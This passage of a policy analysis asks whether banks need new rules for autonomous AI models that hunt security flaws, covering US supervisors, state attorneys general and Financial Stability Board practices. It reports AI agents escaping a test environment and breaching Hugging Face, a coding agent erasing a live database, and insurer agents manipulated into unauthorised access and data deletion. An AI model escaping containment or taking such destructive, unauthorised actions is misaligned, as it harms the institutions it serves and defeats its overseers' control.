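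Even a warning sent on time might come too late, because the thieves could have had the list for months before the agency noticed the theft. In the 72 hours the agency allows itself to send the warning, the bank in the earlier example would repair about 25 of its 900 open flaws.

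## Do autonomous security tools need new banking rules?

Banks probably don't need new rules for AI models that hunt for security flaws, because existing duties already cover most of the harm these tools could do. But banks lack guidance on how much testing is enough, and on when an examiner should accept an AI model's work as a security test. The case for new law is stronger for the AI laboratories, because many banks depend on the same few and it is unclear whether US bank supervisors have the power to examine them.

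### The case for relying on existing duties

The US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, citing the pace of change. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) takes this to mean that definitive guidance is impractical for now, and adds that banks must still deal with the risks. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve thinks banks should decide their own best uses of new technology. She was already wary of regulating AI as a category in November 2024, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*.

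People who don't want lighter regulation have also taken this view. In January 2024, officials from the Biden-era Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and consumer protection bureau told a fair-housing conference that their agencies already had the legal authority to regulate AI. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, advised caution about new laws that might interfere with those powers.

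The best argument on this side is that detailed rules become outdated quickly. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a supervisor had required banks to prove that their test networks could contain GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, passing that test would have been little evidence that the networks could contain GPT-6 Astra.

But this argument only applies to detailed rules. A binding rule can last if it sets a result and leaves the method to the bank. Australia's 2019 security standard requires banks to test more often when threats change faster, and Singapore caps the downtime of critical systems at four hours a year. Both rules make sense for a tool that nobody had in mind when they were written.

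Trade groups mostly want flexibility. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 because it leaves room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations to AI, PYMNTS reported.

In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, Lindsey Johnson, who heads the Consumer Bankers Association, makes the fullest case for adapting the existing frameworks for model risk and third-party risk. She opposes a "rigid, one-size-fits-all AI regime" but doesn't want supervisors to stay silent either. Since nobody can test every scenario before deployment, she suggests relying more on continuous monitoring, audits and "real-time circuit breakers" that stop a system when something goes wrong.

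One of her own examples, an AI coding agent that reportedly erased a live database in nine seconds, shows the limits of that idea. No analyst would have read the alert in that time, and even an automatic breaker might have tripped too late. When a tool can do irreversible damage this fast, a bank has to rely mostly on limits it sets before the run.

Johnson also credits the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a US law on consumers' electronic payments, with helping those payments grow by making clear who was liable for what. That is a fair point, but the Act is a binding statute, so her example supports clear law at least as well as it supports flexible guidance.

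### Using what examiners already have

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules on banks' use of AI, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

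Sultan Meghji, a former FDIC official, gave banks similar advice in August. He said a bank should write down its criteria for ranking AI uses before ranking any, then put the riskiest uses through its existing programme of validation, monitoring, change management and documentation. Where that programme falls short, the bank should record the gap and the control that compensates for it. For a vulnerability-hunting model, the bank might record that it cannot inspect the training data, so it plants flaws in its own code to test whether the model finds them, and repeats the test after every update.

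The OCC's November framework and the state supervisors' examination guide already take roughly this approach, applying familiar questions to new software. Examiners can start asking these questions now and change them when the models change.

Enforcement is weak because an examiner who gets a poor answer may be able to issue only an observation, which the bank can ignore. This was much of Senator Warren's objection in October. An opinion article in American Banker argues that removing an old framework without replacing it is also dangerous, and cites the risk models that banks trusted before the 2008 crisis, which were wrong on a huge scale. The comparison is a poor fit for false alarms, since an engineer can test a reported flaw by running the exploit. It fits missed flaws better, because a clean report can falsely reassure a whole bank.

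### The attorneys general's case for new law

In a letter dated 23 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked the leaders of Congress to regulate AI immediately. They warned that unchecked AI could soon threaten the financial system. Their main evidence was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment.

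*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general cited a count of more than 17,000 attacker actions and demanded that OpenAI halt some of its riskiest cyber tests. The September group argued that laboratories may be able to prevent such harms, but that their incentives make fast and effective action unlikely.

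Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the group wants in any federal law:

- expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks
- government-led responses to AI incidents, with public findings
- safety leaders who can make critical decisions free of pressure for profit
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence
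- no override of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's letter with the approach of the federal banking agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. The two groups do differ, but they are regulating different things. Everything on the letter's list is aimed at AI developers or the government, and none of it would settle which networks a bank may let its model attack.

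Two of the demands would still help banks. Federal benchmarks could provide evidence about a model that no single bank could gather on its own. Public findings would also let banks learn sooner from incidents, which a laboratory can currently take months to notice.

The last demand puts the attorneys general in conflict with the banks. Johnson wants one federal framework that overrides conflicting state laws, and points out that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145. The Trump administration had rejected calls for federal AI regulation as of September, so for now the states are leading. From 1 January a New York law will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but a bank that uses the developer's model will benefit only if someone passes the warning on.

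Some bank supervisors, such as Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, also lean towards more formal rules. Sources told Anand and colleagues that some jurisdictions may need more formal guidance.

### The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis, monitors financial risks that cross borders. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, cautioned G20 ministers about frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), published on 31 August. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the technology's cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system.

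On 15 October, the FSB published 12 sound practices for adopting AI, after a consultation that began in June. Four cover governance across an institution, and eight cover the life cycle of an AI system, including risk assessment, data, human oversight, security and suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version has more on AI agents, documentation and suppliers than the draft.

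One of its case studies is close to the problem banks face. While testing AI agents, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A vulnerability-hunting model that reads hostile text in open-source code could go wrong in the same way, and it would be better at breaking in.

*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the FSB wants institutions to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. A bank could require approval before its model runs an exploit that might crash a live machine or uses a password it has found. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes how the FSB's June draft had also accepted that people cannot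 monitor agents continuously at scale, and pointed towards using AI to monitor AI. AI monitors should help with volume, but they miss things too, so a bank should keep the firewall as well.

Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, chairs the FSB committee behind this work, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the drafting group. The work contains more advice on AI agents than the Fed's own model guidance does.

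The practices are not binding standards, and institutions can adapt them to their size and risks. But Linklaters predicted in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a note on the draft, that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing duties, including those on cyber resilience. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group, asked the FSB in July to ensure that the practices do not become prescriptive supervisory expectations (GFMA (2026)). In November the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported.

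### Four gaps

Supporters of new rules have to show that the existing ones leave something out. Four problems with vulnerability-hunting models seem the most likely omissions.

| Gap | Do existing texts cover it? | Could guidance close it? | Is legislation necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed evidence that an agent is fit for use | Partly: several call for testing, but none sets an amount | Mostly | Not for banks; it could make laboratories submit to common tests |
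| Unclear responsibility among bank, supplier and agent | Yes, between the bank and its supervisor | Yes, inside the bank | Only to shift liability to the laboratory or make it hand over records |
| Shared blind spots when many banks use one model | Barely | Partly | Only if banks or laboratories won't cooperate |
| No standard for accepting an AI-produced test | Partly: the EU's threat-led tests require human testers | Yes, for ordinary tests | Only to let an agent replace those testers |

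### What evidence is enough?

Examiners have no agreed basis for comparing a bank that shows 300 clean runs with one that shows 20 attempts at an impossible task. JPMorgan Chase, one of the most experienced users of these tools, told the FSB that many practices for governing agents are "nascent" and that firms apply them unevenly. The bank asked for descriptions that are concrete enough to act on but don't prescribe technical methods, and noted that some controls depend on what suppliers can provide.

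Guidance could name the kinds of evidence for banks to report without setting pass marks. A bank might report how many planted flaws the tool found, what it did when given an impossible task, and when staff last practised stopping it. A fixed pass mark, such as finding 80% of planted flaws, would tempt banks to plant easy ones.

The stop drill may be the most urgent item, given American Banker's June article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, told the paper that having a switch matters less than rehearsing its use, with the trigger, the fallback and the person in charge decided in advance.

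A standard record would also make it easier to compare banks. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that may have a commercial interest in such records, argued to the FSB that supervisors often can't tell whether a control operated when it was needed. It wants time-stamped, traceable records for important AI systems. With the model's commands, each approval and everything the firewall blocked in one sequence, an examiner could check a bank's account of a run in an afternoon.

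Guidance cannot give banks the skill or computing power to measure how a frontier model behaves under pressure. Congress could have government experts run these tests once for everyone, as the attorneys general propose, and each bank would then test only its own setup.

### Who is responsible?

Suppose an AI lab updates its model, and the next day a bank's engineer runs it with a network map that is a year out of date. The model follows an old connection and deletes a queue of payments. The update, the map and the model's choices all contributed to the deletion.

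For a supervisor, responsibility falls fairly clearly on the bank, which put the model on its network and answers for the payments. American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks* reports that Michael Barr, then a senior Federal Reserve official, rejected the excuse that "this other institution did it" when discussing fair lending. The agencies' supplier guidance and DORA also put responsibility on the bank. The model cannot share that responsibility, since it has no money to pay a fine and no job to lose.

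Responsibility is much less clear inside the bank, where the security team, the network team and the purchasing department could blame one another. Supervisors can fix this by asking banks, in guidance, to name one owner who approves the scope of each series of runs and hears about every supplier update.

It cannot make a laboratory pay for the lost payments or show the bank what changed on Monday. Contracts can do both, but a small bank has little power to demand such terms. Congress could change that by setting default rules on liability and access to records, much as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act did for payments. It would first have to decide how much a supplier is at fault when its model behaves badly on a network that the bank should have closed off.

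### What if every bank's model misses the same flaw?

Barr also warned in 2024 about a handful of AI models that are "very concentrated and correlated with each other". He was worried about traders all selling at once. Security searches have a similar problem, and simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

Suppose 50 banks run the same software, and there is a 30% chance that an AI model cannot recognise a certain flaw in it, however often the banks run the model. If all 50 use that model, there is a 30% chance that every one of them misses the flaw. If half use a second model that fails independently at the same rate, the chance that every bank misses it falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If some banks use a third such model, the chance falls below 3%. Real models learn from much of the same data, so their failures overlap and the gain would be smaller.

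Together, the banks therefore need two or three models and a way to share what each one finds, rather than three models each. The FSB's practice on suppliers doesn't go that far, because under it each institution considers concentration in its own supply chain.

Supervisors could do a good deal without new law. They can ask which model each bank uses, publish how many banks use each one, and set up more forums like the Bank of England's. In line with Bailey's call for firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", they could also run an exercise in which every user of one model learns of the same missed flaw at the same time. Forcing banks to use different models would probably take legislation or a formal rule. It would also be a mistake while only a few laboratories make models this good, because it might push some banks onto a worse tool.

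### When does a run count as a security test?

Suppose a bank runs a model three times on its payments code, finds no flaws and files a one-page report. The US security standards don't make clear whether that counts as a test, and no published text explains what an examiner should look for.

This is the easiest of the four gaps to close. The agencies could list what a report must contain before examiners give it weight: the exact model version, the systems tested, the number of runs, the share of planted flaws the model found and the independent person who chose the targets. They could also let an examiner pick one target and watch the bank repeat the run. The three-run report would fail several of these requirements, and the bank could see which ones.

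The FSB's June draft encouraged institutions to use AI tools in managing cyber risk and to include AI scenarios in their cyber tests, as Regulation Tomorrow reports. Neither recommendation specifies when an examiner should accept the result.

Guidance would not be enough to allow fully autonomous threat-led tests in the EU, because the law requires human testers. The EU has little reason to change this requirement yet, since it ensures that someone can explain what happened if a test takes down a payments system.

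### The risk of rules that are too strict

Attackers don't follow banking rules, so if a rule keeps a bank from running AI models on its own code, the bank loses its chance to find the flaws first. The Bank Policy Institute calls this "the risks of not innovating", although it was writing mainly about defences against deepfakes and fake identities. Anand and colleagues report that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike believes a person in China used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code in an attack on South Korean banks.

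A badly designed rule could do this without banning anything. Suppose a bank has to spend 90 days validating each new version of a model, and its supplier releases one every 60 days. The bank would approve each version 30 days after the next one came out, so it would always be using a model that the supplier had already replaced. An attacker could use the newest version on the day of its release.

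The check on a new version should depend on what the tool does. A version that only reads source code might need two days of tests on planted flaws. One that attacks a test copy should also go through the decoy and the stop drill, and one that patches live systems might need the full 90 days.

There is little evidence so far that banking rules have kept anyone from getting the tool. Anthropic's choice of customers and the US order in June limited access far more in 2026. DORA's contract terms may still deter a laboratory from supplying banks, and trade groups would have a much stronger case if they could name a bank that had lost access for that reason.

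Timing is a better reason to start with guidance. A senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters in October that AI could do major damage to banks and markets within six months. Canada's guideline on model risk takes effect 20 months after its final version came out. If the executive is even roughly right, a rule that supervisors start drafting now would come too late, but by the spring they could publish a two-page note on what examiners will accept as evidence.
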